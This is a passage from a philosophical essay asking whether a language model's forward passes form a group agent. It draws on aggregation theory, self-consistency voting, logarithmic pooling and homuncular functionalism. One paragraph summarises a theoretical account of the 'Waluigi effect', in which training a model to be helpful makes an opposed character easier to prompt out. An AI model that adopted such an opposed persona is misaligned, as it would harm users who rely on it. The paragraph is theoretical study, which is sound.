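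In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) allow the text to differ from what the large model would have written, as long as the reasoning does not change. They compared a model of 1.5 billion weights with one of 32 billion on 7.6 million tokens of the larger model's writing. Given the same text, the two predicted a different next token only 11% of the time. Many of those differences were trivial, such as "let us" for "let's", and differences that changed the reasoning occurred at only 4.9% of all tokens. When asked to compute 9999², for example, the large model wrote that this was hard and that it would rewrite the calculation, whereas the small one would have started to state an answer. Fu and colleagues trained a router to call the large model at such points. The mixture was about as accurate as the large model and 2.8 times as fast.

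If each token were a member's contribution, most members of this team would be interchangeable, and a few would decide where the reasoning went. Human teams can be like that too. But these results suggest that what matters is the text and how well each addition continues it, not which network, let alone which forward pass, supplied a particular word.

### Why a chain is not a vote

On the setwise model of a committee, a procedure $F$ combines the members' complete sets of judgments:

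$$J = F(J_1, \dots, J_n)$$

In a chain, write $s_0$ for the prompt and $s_t$ for the text after $t$ tokens. One function $f$, the network, gives the probabilities at every step:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} \oplus \text{sample}\big(f(s_{t-1})\big)$$

The symbol ⊕ means that the program appends the token to the text. Nothing here plays the part of $F$, because each step takes the result of the previous one as its input, and the last text is the outcome. No pass produces a set of judgments either, since its output concerns only the next token. The order of the passes also matters, whereas a committee's majority is the same whoever votes first. The pass that leads to "75" could not have come before the one that leads to "carry".

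The discursive dilemma shows what this changes. Suppose a model has to judge whether the bridge will bear the lorry, whether the road beyond is clear, and whether both are true. Suppose also that its answers reflect a probability of 0.40 that both are true, 0.35 that only the bridge claim is, and 0.25 that only the road claim is, and that the sampler always takes the more probable answer.

| | In three separate conversations | In one chain: bridge, road, both | In one chain: both, bridge, road |
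|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge will bear the lorry? | Yes (0.75) | Yes (0.75) | Yes (0.58) |
| Road is clear? | Yes (0.65) | Yes (0.53) | No (1.00) |
| Both? | No (0.60) | Yes (1.00) | No (0.60) |

If someone asks the three questions in separate conversations, no pass has access to another's answer, and the verdicts contradict one another just as those of A, B and C did. If the questions come one after another in a single chain, the contradiction disappears. After a "yes" for the bridge, the probability that the road is clear is 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.53. After two yeses, the only consistent answer to the third question is another yes.

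The result depends on the order, as it does under the sequential priority rule. If the question about both comes first, the model answers no and then has to answer that the road is blocked. But a chain can be more flexible than that rule, because a later pass can produce "wait, I should check the road again" and the passes after it can produce a different verdict. Consistency isn't guaranteed either, because a real model might still give "no" some probability after two yeses, and the sampler might draw it.

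A committee could also divide up its work, with an engineer judging the bridge, a police officer judging the road, and a third member drawing the conclusion. This is closer to the chain, since no one has to judge everything. But the engineer and the police officer have different knowledge, while all three passes have the same weights. Any of the passes could make the same contribution about the road if it had the same text to work from.

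### Voting over whole chains

Lu and colleagues describe self-consistency, a familiar method in which votes do take place. It samples several reasoning chains for the same problem and picks the most common answer. Each chain is generated without access to the others. If the problem calls for verdicts on the bridge, the road and both, each chain can give all three.

Aggregation theory applies directly here. Three chains could give the same verdicts as A, B and C, and the majority verdicts would then be inconsistent in the same way. The voters are chains, not passes, and like the greenhouse sensors they needn't be agents for this to happen. The problem doesn't arise if the chains vote only on a final number, because then there is only one question.

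Voting helps most when the voters make different mistakes. If three independent chains each have a 0.7 chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority has a chance of

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

But the chains come from the same weights, so they may well share their errors. They are even less independent if they share text. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) describes a method that cuts one chain at successive points and has the same model complete it from each point. The resulting chains all begin with the same words, and those cut latest share the most text.

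Cheng and colleagues tested agreement among different models that were given the same partial reasoning. When all four weaker models first gave the same answer to an AIME problem, the researchers stopped the stronger model's reasoning and used that answer. This used 68% of the reasoning, but accuracy was about 12 percentage points below the stronger model's own. Waiting until the same answer had persisted for two steps used 82% of the reasoning, and accuracy was 1.5 points above the stronger model's own. These figures are for models that had to answer immediately. Like committee members who have all read the same unfinished report, the models could easily agree on a false answer, and a third of the first agreements came before the correct answer had appeared in the text.

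### How many passes are there?

Anyone who wants to call the passes members of a group ought to be able to count them. We can picture the computation as a grid, with a column for each token the network processes and a row for each layer. The model produces nineteen tokens but never has to process the last one. If the prompt for the sum has six tokens and the network has forty layers, the grid has 6 + 18 = 24 columns and 24 × 40 = 960 cells.

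With a cache, the first pass fills the six columns of the prompt, and eighteen further passes fill one column each. If the network is instead given the prompt and the first eighteen tokens of the finished answer all at once, a single pass fills all 24 columns. Apart from rounding, it computes the same numbers in every cell, because the mask prevents any column from depending on those to its right. *Notes on Transformer Consciousness*, an essay whose author calls it very speculative, uses this to argue that if a transformer had experiences, reading a text would be the same for it as writing it, since no component could detect the difference.

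This is awkward for the idea that each pass is a member, whatever we think about experience. The same cells can belong to nineteen passes or to one. Without a cache there would still be nineteen passes, but they would fill 285 columns, because each would recompute everything to its left. With speculative decoding, the large model might need five or six passes, depending on how many of the draft's tokens the program accepted. A committee of three still has three members if its secretary collects the votes in one envelope, but the number of passes depends on how an engineer scheduled the arithmetic.

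The obvious reply is that an answer must be written before it can be read. When the model writes, the network can't fill the last column until the eighteenth token exists, and that token is drawn from the probabilities in the column before. The draws must happen in order, and any of them could have turned out differently. When the model reads, all the tokens already exist, and the probabilities at each position are forecasts that don't affect the text. Speculative decoding doesn't avoid the sequence, since something must first propose the tokens that the large model checks.

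So generation has a definite number of steps, nineteen in this case, however the program batches the work. But each step consists of a column of the grid and the sampler's draw, and the sampler isn't part of any forward pass. Taking steps in a fixed order also doesn't make something a group. A child who adds 27 and 48 on paper has to write down the carry before she can use it, and she isn't a group.

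### Treating probabilities as agents

It might still be possible to find a group inside a single step. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the tokens that could come next. A composite agent is a combination of several such distributions $P_1, \dots, P_n$, with weights $\beta_i$ that add up to one. They combine them by logarithmic pooling:

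$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

$Z$ is the total over all outcomes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. An agent's utility from an outcome is its log score, $\log P_i(o)$, so the more probable the agent thought the outcome, the higher its utility. They chose this utility because it is the pretraining penalty with its sign reversed. An agent benefits from joining the group if its expected log score is higher when outcomes follow the pooled distribution than when they follow its own.

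Suppose there are three possible rhymes, "light", "fight" and "sight", and two agents with equal weights.

| | Light | Fight | Sight | Expected log score of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.375 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.375 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |
| Average of the two | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.417 |

The logarithmic pool gives more weight to outcomes that both agents find likely, so both do better than alone. Simple averaging (linear pooling) makes both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some agents better off without making any worse off. With logarithmic pooling, every member can benefit if there are at least three outcomes, but not if there are only two. With two outcomes, the pooled probability of "light" must lie between the agents' own probabilities. The agent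 with the higher probability would gain from the lower pooled one only if it thought "light" less likely than not, and the other agent would gain from the higher pooled one only if it thought "light" more likely than not. These conditions can't both hold, because the first agent gives "light" the higher probability.

They also prove that an agent can benefit from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. They apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to prompt into the opposite character. Under their assumptions, if a benevolent component gains weight while the overall distribution has to stay nearly the same, an opposed component gains weight to compensate. They prove that, to a first approximation, bringing out this opposed component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the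 benevolent one alone.

This doesn't make the passes of a chain a group. Lee and colleagues analyse one fixed moment, so their subagents combine to produce the probabilities for a single token. All the factors in a logarithmic pool concern that same token. The probability of a whole answer is also a product, but each of its factors is the probability of the next token given the tokens before it.

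Their definition of an agent is also much less demanding than List and Pettit's, which treats beliefs and goals as separate states. Here one distribution represents both, so an agent that expects "light" also prefers it. On this definition, a weather forecast that gives a 90% chance of rain would count as wanting rain. This may be a useful way to model a network trained on log scores, but it removes the distinction between beliefs and goals that the detective's and shopper's lists illustrate. The distribution also can't act by itself, because something has to sample from it.

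The decomposition isn't unique either. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution $P$ with no zero probabilities is the logarithmic pool of $n$ different distributions, for any $n$ of two or more. For example, with two equal weights, if the first subagent is any other distribution $Q$ with no zero probabilities and the second is proportional to $P^2/Q$, their pool is $P$. So if a forward pass gives every token some probability, its output can be decomposed into infinitely many sets of subagents, and the output alone gives no reason to prefer one set over another. Lee and colleagues accept that the components need not correspond to a circuit or persona inside a trained model, and call names such as "Waluigi" heuristic. To show that a network contains such subagents, researchers would have to find them in its internal computations, much as they found the states for "spider" and "light".

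## How does homuncular functionalism build a mind from simpler parts?

Lee and colleagues describe agents inside an agent. Philosophers and psychologists have long distrusted such explanations, because it is easy to explain a person's ability by giving the same ability to something inside the person. Homuncular functionalism allows intelligent-seeming parts inside a mind, but only if we can keep replacing them with simpler parts until only mechanisms remain.

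### The little man in the head

One way to explain sight is to say that the eyes send a picture to the brain, where a little man, or homunculus, looks at it. But the little man must then be able to see, and explaining his sight in the same way requires a smaller man in his head, and so on without end. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, points out that the little man would need eyes to watch the nerve cells, legs to get from one to another, and a brain to remember what he saw. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* describes popular books of the 1920s and 1930s that showed the brain as a set of offices, with little men operating the machinery. More serious theories can make the same mistake. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, complained in 1980 that many psychological models had renamed the little man "the executive" and left him all the difficult work.

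The psychologist Fred Attneave defended homunculi in 1961, arguing that a regress follows only if "we try to make the homunculus do everything". A homunculus has less to do than the whole person if something outside it already detects edges and colours. It could even contain a smaller homunculus, provided that it did some work that the smaller one didn't.

In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor made fun of an account of shoe-tying in which a little man inside us looks up the instructions in a book. But he thought a little man could legitimately stand in, as a "representative pro tem", for a set of instructions that mentions no unexplained mental process. Robert Cummins (1983) likewise explained a psychological ability by breaking it down into an organised set of less problematic ones. By then Daniel Dennett had turned the idea into a procedure, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). William Lycan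 named the approach homuncular functionalism.

### From a question down to a switch

Gessell and De Brigard (2018) explain in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* that Dennett took his procedure from artificial intelligence. A programmer wants a computer to understand questions in English, and describes the task as if the computer were a person. She then draws a flow chart that divides the task among evaluators, rememberers, overseers and so on, and shows what each passes to the others. These parts still seem intelligent, so she divides their jobs too. She repeats this until the remaining jobs are adding, subtracting or picking "the larger of two numbers when directed to", which a machine can do.

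Dennett doesn't trace a particular question through every level, but we can do so for one part of an invented program. Someone types "Will the bridge bear the lorry?" At the first level, a reader turns the question into a request for two numbers. A rememberer looks them up and finds that the lorry weighs 44 tonnes and the bridge can carry 40. An evaluator picks the larger number. An overseer calls on the others in the right order and prints "No" because the larger number is the lorry's.

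The evaluator seems to judge something, so we divide its job among comparers at a second level. Computers store numbers in binary, and each comparer handles one column of digits. The comparers work from left to right, and the first to find a difference determines which number is larger.

| | 32s | 16s | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry (44) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge (40) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
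| Comparer's result | Same | Same | Same | Lorry | Not needed | Not needed |

A comparer does even less than the evaluator, because it handles only two digits, each 0 or 1, rather than whole numbers. At the third level it consists of switches. The lorry's digit is larger only if it is 1 and the bridge's is 0. So we put two switches on one wire, one that closes when the lorry's digit is 1 and one that closes when the bridge's digit is 0. Current flows only if both are closed. A second pair detects in the same way when the bridge's digit is larger. Nobody would say that a switch judges anything, so we have discharged the evaluator.

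The switches are simple, but their arrangement matters. If the comparers worked from right to left and stopped at the first difference, the program would sometimes pick the wrong number. Given 6 (110) and 5 (101), it would find a difference in the 1s column and pick 5. Part of what looked like the evaluator's intelligence is therefore in the order in which simple parts act.

The rest of the program still contains homunculi. The reader has by far the hardest job, and saying that it "turns the question into a request" explains almost nothing about how it does so. Until someone divides that job into simpler ones too, how the program understands English remains mostly unexplained.

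The regress must also end after finitely many steps, in parts that need no intelligence at all. It isn't enough for each level to be less clever than the one above, because a series can shrink for ever without reaching zero, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on does. Only a worked-out analysis can show that we reach such parts.

Nizami thinks the whole approach fails. He argues that if homunculi are nested and each controls the next, they all have the same responsibilities, so none is simpler. He also objects that neurons don't sit inside other neurons, as the homunculi would have to. Attneave's picture of nested homunculi is open to these objections, but the evaluator isn't, because its comparers replace the little man instead of working under him. Nizami's more basic complaint is that thoughts about things can't be reduced to parts that have no such thoughts. The example of the switches doesn't answer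 this, because a critic can say that the program never had a thought about lorries.

### A way to explain minds, or what minds are

Dennett's procedure is partly advice to researchers. He thought psychologists could build up from small units or work down from whole abilities, and he recommended working down. Behaviourists had started from links between stimulus and response, which he thought were the wrong units. Neurons might be the right ones, but he thought there were too many of them, and their interactions were too complicated, for anyone to make sense of the brain's central workings by starting there.

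This could be good advice even if it didn't tell us what a particular mind consists of, because we can divide the same ability in more than one way. One program might work out 27 + 48 by adding the columns and carrying the 1, and another by counting up 48 steps from 27. Both divide into jobs that a machine can do. To find out which describes a certain child, we can look at her mistakes. A child who forgets to carry gets 65, whereas one who loses count is more likely to get 74 or 76. Saying that her mind is made up in one of these ways means that something in her really does those jobs.

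Lycan (1987), in *Consciousness*, makes that stronger claim. On his view, a conscious being is a hierarchy of systems that represent things. Closer To Truth's *Lycan's Homuncular Functionalism* summarises him as building mental states from simpler "sub-agents" that represent and monitor other states. Lycan picks out the parts by what they are for, as a heart valve is for stopping blood from flowing backwards. A leaking valve is still a valve, but a bad one. Similarly, we can call a rememberer that returns the wrong weight faulty only because it has a job. Whether something counts as a job or as the thing that does it depends on the level. A psychologist may treat a neuron as equipment that carries a signal, while a cell biologist divides it into parts with jobs of their own.

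Dennett's commitment is weaker. According to Gessell and De Brigard, he thinks two systems can have the same beliefs even if entirely different programs produce them, as long as the intentional stance works for both. On this view, analyzing a believer into homunculi explains how it works but doesn't define what a believer is.

### Must the parts be stupider?

Other sciences have no rule against giving a part the same ability as the whole, so it is unclear why psychology should have one. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, mentions an animal that digests its food partly because parasites in its gut digest it. He also borrows an example from Richard Rorty, in which the bodies of the solar system revolve as they do because particles in their atoms revolve in the same way.

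Sober rejects the usual view that explaining a mind by clever homunculi is as empty as the explanation given by the doctor in Molière's play, who says that a sleeping potion works by its "dormitive virtue", meaning its power to make people sleep. Sober argues that the doctor's explanation is true but tells us almost nothing, whereas the claim that I see because a little man in my head sees is astonishing but false. If surgeons opened a man's head and found clever little people wired to his eyes and muscles, they would have learned a great deal about why he doesn't walk into walls.

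Finding little people inside a man who see for him wouldn't tell us what seeing is. Sober distinguishes explaining a particular event, such as this man's seeing this page, from explaining a type of event, such as seeing in general. The little people explain the particular event. But since they see too, a theory of seeing has to cover them as well as the man, and at some point it has to explain seeing in terms of things that can't see.

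This means the requirement applies to theories of what a mental ability is, not to everything that has the ability. So a homuncular functionalist can accept that a mind may contain other minds, but must say that their presence wouldn't explain what minds are.

Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, goes further and denies that repeating an ability from one level to the next is a mistake. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. This puzzles no one, because we know from experience what vibrating is and can use equations to determine when something vibrates. Figdor thinks that psychology is now acquiring similar equations. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for choices between two options, such as deciding whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. In the model, noisy evidence adds up until it reaches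 the threshold for one answer.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that each piece of evidence favours the right answer with probability 0.6 and the wrong one with probability 0.4. Someone who answers after one piece is right 60% of the time. Someone who waits until one answer is three pieces ahead is right with probability

$$\frac{0.6^3}{0.6^3 + 0.4^3} \approx 0.77$$

but needs about eight pieces on average. People behave like this too, making more mistakes when an experimenter tells them to hurry. Researchers have since used the model to study fruit flies with a genetic flaw that also occurs in humans. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 1981 model of learning, in which a system learns to predict what will follow, was intended from the start for groups of neurons as well as whole animals. If the same equations fit the part and the whole, Figdor sees no reason to say that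 only the whole decides or predicts.

But the equation above also fits a gambler. If he bets a pound at a time with a 0.6 chance of winning each bet, and stops when he is three pounds up or down, he has a 0.77 chance of finishing ahead. His wallet keeps a running total that stops at a threshold, and it hasn't decided anything. Figdor accepts that "decide" needn't mean the same thing wherever the equations fit, but she thinks science normally extends words like "rotate" to new cases when the same equations fit. However, rotating is just the motion the equations describe, whereas deciding seems to involve more than a total reaching a limit.

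Even if neurons decide, the proteins inside them presumably don't. So at some level a thing that decides is made of things that can't, and we need to explain how. Figdor gives us reason to drop the rule that every level must be stupider than the one above it, but no reason to stop looking for a level with no intelligence.

### Can a part of a person remember?

In 2003 the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected that only a whole animal can see, remember or decide, and that it is nonsense, not merely false, to say that a part of its brain does. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. An orchestra can be out of time with itself, but it makes no sense to say this of a triangle player who plays one note.

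Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, brings this charge against Dennett's practice of taking the intentional stance towards the brain and attributing increasingly simple psychological abilities to its parts. Dennett replies that the parts have only what he calls "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of these abilities, which become more limited at each level down.

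This works only if we can eventually do without the psychological words. The program's rememberer "remembers" the lorry's weight, but we could say instead, without losing anything, that it returns the number stored under a name. In 1978 nobody could have done the same for the reader that "understands" the question. That word was a label for work still to be done, and treating it as an explanation would have been a mistake. Using such words seems reasonable as long as everyone remembers which are only labels.

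Figdor thinks Dennett concedes too much in his reply by assuming, without waiting for evidence, that a word like "remember" changes its meaning whenever scientists apply it to a part. Sober notes that Dennett once called it a category mistake to say that parts of a person see or believe, which is close to what Bennett and Hacker say. But if clever little people are possible, this can't be a category mistake, since we would easily understand someone who told us what the little people could see.

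### Neurons are not clerks

Dennett later changed his mind about the tidy hierarchy. In Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he wrote that his account was basically right but that he had come to regret the words "committee" and "machine". The blog Conscious Entities (2013) treated this as a confession of a serious mistake. Dennett set out his revised view again in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), which Gessell and De Brigard discuss.

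The word "committee" suggested an efficient office with clear lines of reporting, in which neurons were obedient clerks. Dennett now thinks that neurons are more enterprising. Like free-living single cells, they have to get energy and repair themselves, and he suggests that they also seek useful connections with other neurons. He borrows the phrase "selfish neurons" from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. To find parts with no interests of their own, we have to look inside the neuron, at the proteins that move things around.

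Gessell and De Brigard add evidence that neurons aren't simple switches. Some pass signals directly through physical links called gap junctions, as well as across synapses. Some release chemicals into the space around them, which can influence a whole circuit. A single neuron may also carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time.

Gessell and De Brigard think this could do much more damage to the hierarchy than moving its bottom down from the neuron to its proteins. A psychologist who works downwards divides memory into parts that encode and parts that retrieve, and neuroscientists then look for the cells that do these jobs. But if we start from the cells and ask what matters to them, we may find that a network's job is to predict whether some property P is present, and P need not appear anywhere in the psychologist's account of memory. If it doesn't, the hierarchy that starts from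 the person and the one that starts from the neuron may never meet. A researcher who records the network's activity then wouldn't know whether to interpret it as retrieving a memory or as predicting P.

It needn't be a problem if different things matter to the part and the whole. A payroll clerk may care mainly about her pension and still pay everyone the right salary, because her employer rewards her for doing the job properly. Cells that survive by being useful to other cells could be in a similar position. It would be worse if the boundaries didn't match, so that the same cells did some encoding along with several other things, and no group of cells was the encoder. Then the psychologist's flow chart might still help someone write a program, but it would be wrong as an account of what a human mind consists of. Gessell and De Brigard present this mismatch as a possibility, so it is a reason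 to check the flow chart against the brain, but not yet to abandon it.

### A head full of people

Another worry is that a system made of clever parts might satisfy a functionalist's definition of a mind without having a mind. Block raises it in *Troubles with Functionalism* against theories that define mental states by a machine table, which lists what a system does in each state when it receives each input. He illustrates such a table with a drinks machine that takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and sells Coke for ten cents.

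| | State 1: ten cents to pay | State 2: five cents to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

The table shows only how the states relate to coins, drinks and each other, not what they consist of. Nobody thinks that the machine in state 2 wants a nickel. But on the simplest version of functionalism, a person's mental states are states in a far larger table of this kind.

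Block imagines a body like yours with a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs control a bank of lights inside it, buttons control the nerves that move the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. A crowd of little men inside each carry out one box of your table. One of them waits until the card shows G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Each job takes very little intelligence, but together the little men make the body react to everything as you would.

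In a second version, Block replaces the little men with the people of China, whom he puts at a billion. They have two-way radios, satellites display the card, and for one hour they run an artificial body. Each citizen carries out one box of the table, as each little man did, so nobody plays the part of a neuron. Block answers the objection that such a system would be too slow to have a mind by saying that we might one day meet creatures who seemed almost inanimate until we watched them in time-lapse films, and we wouldn't call them mindless for being slow.

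Block doubts that the system feels anything. If pain is a state in the table, the system is in pain whenever it is in that state, so if it isn't in pain, pain must be something more. He admits that his doubt is only an intuition, and that a lump of grey matter doesn't seem likely to have feelings either. But we know that brains can feel, because we have them. And we don't need to suppose that the system screams because it is in pain, since we know that someone designed it to imitate our screams.

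Homuncular functionalists can partly distance themselves from this system. Its little men do jobs stupid enough for a machine, as the theory demands, but it has no rememberer, evaluator or anything else between the whole table and the single boxes. Lycan could say that it lacks the right parts, each with its own purpose. This reply wouldn't help if Block rebuilt the head so that little men staffed all the subsystems that a person has.

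Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, describes a similar case, in which surgeons replace the neurons of a man called Fred with homunculi in a series of operations. Cuda is responding to John Searle, who had argued that a device that copied only the pattern of a brain's neuron firings would lack the brain's power to produce mental states. Fred's case makes this harder to believe. He behaves as he always did, because each homunculus, unlike the devices that replaced the court's judges, does everything for its neighbours that the neuron it replaced did. If Fred has no experiences at the end, it is hard to believe that they vanished when one neuron was replaced, or that they faded gradually, since halfway through he would then have been complaining of terrible pain while hardly feeling any.

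Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, develops the fading qualia argument with silicon chips in place of homunculi, and concludes that how a system is organised fully determines what it experiences. That could be true even if only neurons can support experience, because, as Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the laws of nature may limit which materials can have the required organisation. Dennett has come to a similar view. The evidence about gap junctions and released chemicals also supports it, since a homunculus who only answered a telephone couldn't replace a neuron that interacts in these ways.

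Fred's case doesn't refute Block either. Fred keeps the organisation of a human brain down to single neurons, while the crowd in the hollow head only has to follow the table. Someone could therefore believe that Fred is in pain and doubt that the nation is.

### Can a subject consist of subjects?

Hilary Putnam had already tried to exclude such cases in 1967, when he proposed that pain is a functional state. He added that nothing capable of feeling pain divides into parts that each have the kind of organisation that pain requires. He wanted to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain.

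Block tries to make this condition precise. If it means that a creature in pain can't consist entirely of sentient parts, it doesn't exclude his hollow-headed body, which has insentient arms and legs. Forbidding any sentient parts would exclude pregnant women and people with sentient parasites. So he considers an intermediate condition, that sentient parts must not play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

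Block then gives a counterexample set in a distant region of the universe, where matter is infinitely divisible and there are intelligent people smaller than our electrons. They build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them to imitate oxygen, carbon and other elements. You settle there, breathe the air and eat the plants, and after a few years your body consists mainly of spaceships with crews. Your synapses work as before, so Block thinks that you can still feel pain, even though your chemistry now depends on the crews.

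He concludes that what the parts' minds contribute matters more than whether the parts have minds. The crews affect your physics but not how you process information, whereas in the hollow head the little men do the processing. This distinction is more useful than Putnam's blanket exclusion, but vaguer. Fred's homunculi fall somewhere between the two cases, since they replace his neurons without changing how his brain processes anything.

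Theories of group agency start from the kind of case Putnam wanted to exclude. List and Pettit's groups are single agents whose members are also agents, and this isn't considered a problem for the theory. One reason is that Putnam and Block are writing about pain, while List and Pettit are writing about views and goals. We can say that a company intends to deliver in March without asking whether it can feel pain.

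Homuncular parts and group members also play different roles in explanation. In Dennett's analysis, the evaluator has no existence apart from its job. We could analyse the job of a company's accountant in the same way, dividing "the company pays its suppliers" into checking invoices against orders and authorising payments, then dividing those jobs until we reach additions that a machine could do. This would explain how the company works out what it owes without mentioning the accountant's own mind. But she can also resign, or enter the wrong figures out of spite, and the analysis doesn't explain why the company goes on paying when she is bored or angry. Pettit's answer is that she acquiesces in her role, an explanation we don't need for an evaluator made of switches.

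Homuncular functionalism is therefore compatible with the idea that groups of people hold together because of their members' aims. Like Pettit's view of animals, it conflicts with the claim that any agent with parts must have agents among them. The conflict remains even if Dennett is right that neurons have interests, because neurons are made of proteins, which he calls "motiveless automata".

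## Are forward passes the kind of part that homuncular functionalism needs?

A homunculus needs no beliefs or goals, so doubts about whether a single forward pass has an aim don't rule the pass out as a homunculus, and might even count in its favour. But a homunculus must have a simpler job than the system it helps to explain, and it must be a component of that system, as the evaluator and the rememberer were components of the program that compared the lorry with the bridge.

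### Four places to look for homunculi

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24, and it writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408." If every number, sign and punctuation mark is one token, the answer takes eighteen passes. We could look at four levels for the parts that do the multiplication.

| Level | Example | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | All eighteen tokens | Multiply 17 by 24 |
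| Step | "17 × 4 = 68" | Find one of the two smaller products |
| Pass | The eleventh pass, which leads to "68" | Give a probability for each possible next token |
| Circuit | Components that bring the earlier "340" to the current position | Copy a number from one place to another |

Dividing the chain into steps works much as Dennett recommended. Multiplying by 24 in one's head is hard, but multiplying by 20, multiplying by 4 and adding the results are each easier.

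Circuits, groups of components that work together, can also have simple jobs. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of components estimates roughly how large the sum is. Another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95, though neither could add the two numbers alone.

The pass doesn't fit between the step and the circuit, because its job in the table is the same for all eighteen passes and is broader than the job of the whole chain. Multiplying 17 by 24 requires only arithmetic, but giving good probabilities for the next token of any text also requires knowledge of French grammar and some idea of what soldiers do at night.

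We could describe the eleventh pass's job more narrowly, as multiplying 17 by 4. But that is nearly the whole job of the step "17 × 4 = 68", since the four passes before it set out the sum and the one after it adds a comma. So dividing the step into passes divides it by time, but doesn't divide the multiplication.

Circuits don't always fit inside passes either. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) describes how a network continues the words "Michael Jordan plays". One attention mechanism brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the network retrieves the fact about basketball, and a second brings this fact to the position of "plays". If a user typed the three words, one pass could do all of this. If the model had just written them itself, the same circuit would extend over three passes. So a circuit may begin in one pass and finish in another, whereas a comparer is always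 inside the evaluator.

### One comparer used six times

The program that compared the lorry's weight with the bridge's limit had six comparers, one for each column of binary digits. Another machine could have a single comparer that handles the columns in turn, with a counter to keep track of the column. We would say that this machine has one comparer and uses it up to six times. Successive forward passes seem to be like these uses, because they all run the same network with the same weights.

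A processor's clock cycles illustrate the same point. A simple processor could multiply 17 by 24 by working through the binary digits of 24 (11000) from right to left, one per cycle. In each cycle, it adds the current multiple of 17 to a running total if the digit is 1, then doubles the multiple.

| Cycle | Digit of 24 | Multiple of 17 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
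| 3 | 0 | 68 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 136 | 136 |
| 5 | 1 | 272 | 408 |

To explain how the processor multiplies, a homuncular functionalist would list an adder, a circuit that doubles numbers, a store for the total, and a controller that checks the digit. The fifth cycle produces the answer, but it wouldn't be on the list because it is a period in which the parts perform their functions.

Faults also show the difference between a part and an occasion. When Lycan's valve leaks, the fault is in the valve, and a surgeon can replace it. If the total is wrong after the fifth cycle, an engineer looks for the fault in the adder or the wiring, because there is no cycle to repair. Similarly, if the eleventh pass led to "78" instead of "68", someone could try to correct this by changing the prompt or training the network further, but training changes the weights, which every pass shares.

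So the components of the system that writes the chain are one network, the sampler, and some memory for the text and the cache. As a homuncular analysis, this explains almost nothing, because the network does almost everything, like the reader in the invented program, whose job was by far the hardest. To make progress we have to divide the network itself, which has layers with different weights and possibly different jobs.

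### Does the text give each pass a job?

Someone could reply that the passes have different jobs because they have different inputs. After "17 × 4 =" the network multiplies, and after "340 + 68 =" it adds. In a small shop, one person may be the cashier in the morning and the bookkeeper in the afternoon, and we still distinguish the two jobs. If Lycan is right to pick out parts by what they are for, perhaps it doesn't matter that the same network performs every pass.

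This is a good answer to the point about shared weights. But we can also describe what each clock cycle contributes (the fifth adds 272), and that doesn't make the cycles components. The cashier's job is different because it exists apart from any particular morning. Someone can do it again tomorrow, or do it badly for a year. "Multiplying small numbers" is a standing job too, since the network does it in many chains, but "being the eleventh pass" isn't. In another answer, the eleventh pass might produce a comma or a French verb. A model that wrote out the multiplication digit by digit would also spread the multiplier's job over twenty passes.

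Lycan had to consider shared hardware too when he took up the neural networks of the time in *Homuncular functionalism meets PDP* (1991). PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, in which many simple units work at once and each helps to represent many things. In a passage that Figdor quotes, Lycan describes homunculi as a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person. Shared units seem to conflict with this, because if every unit helps with everything, none is a specialist. But if a part is whatever has a certain job, the part can be a pattern of activity spread over many units, much as two departments can share the same desks. The state for "spider" that researchers replaced with "ant" was such a pattern.

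This helps with patterns inside the network, which recur whenever they are needed, but not with passes. A pass multiplies only because certain patterns are active in it, so the patterns are the specialists.

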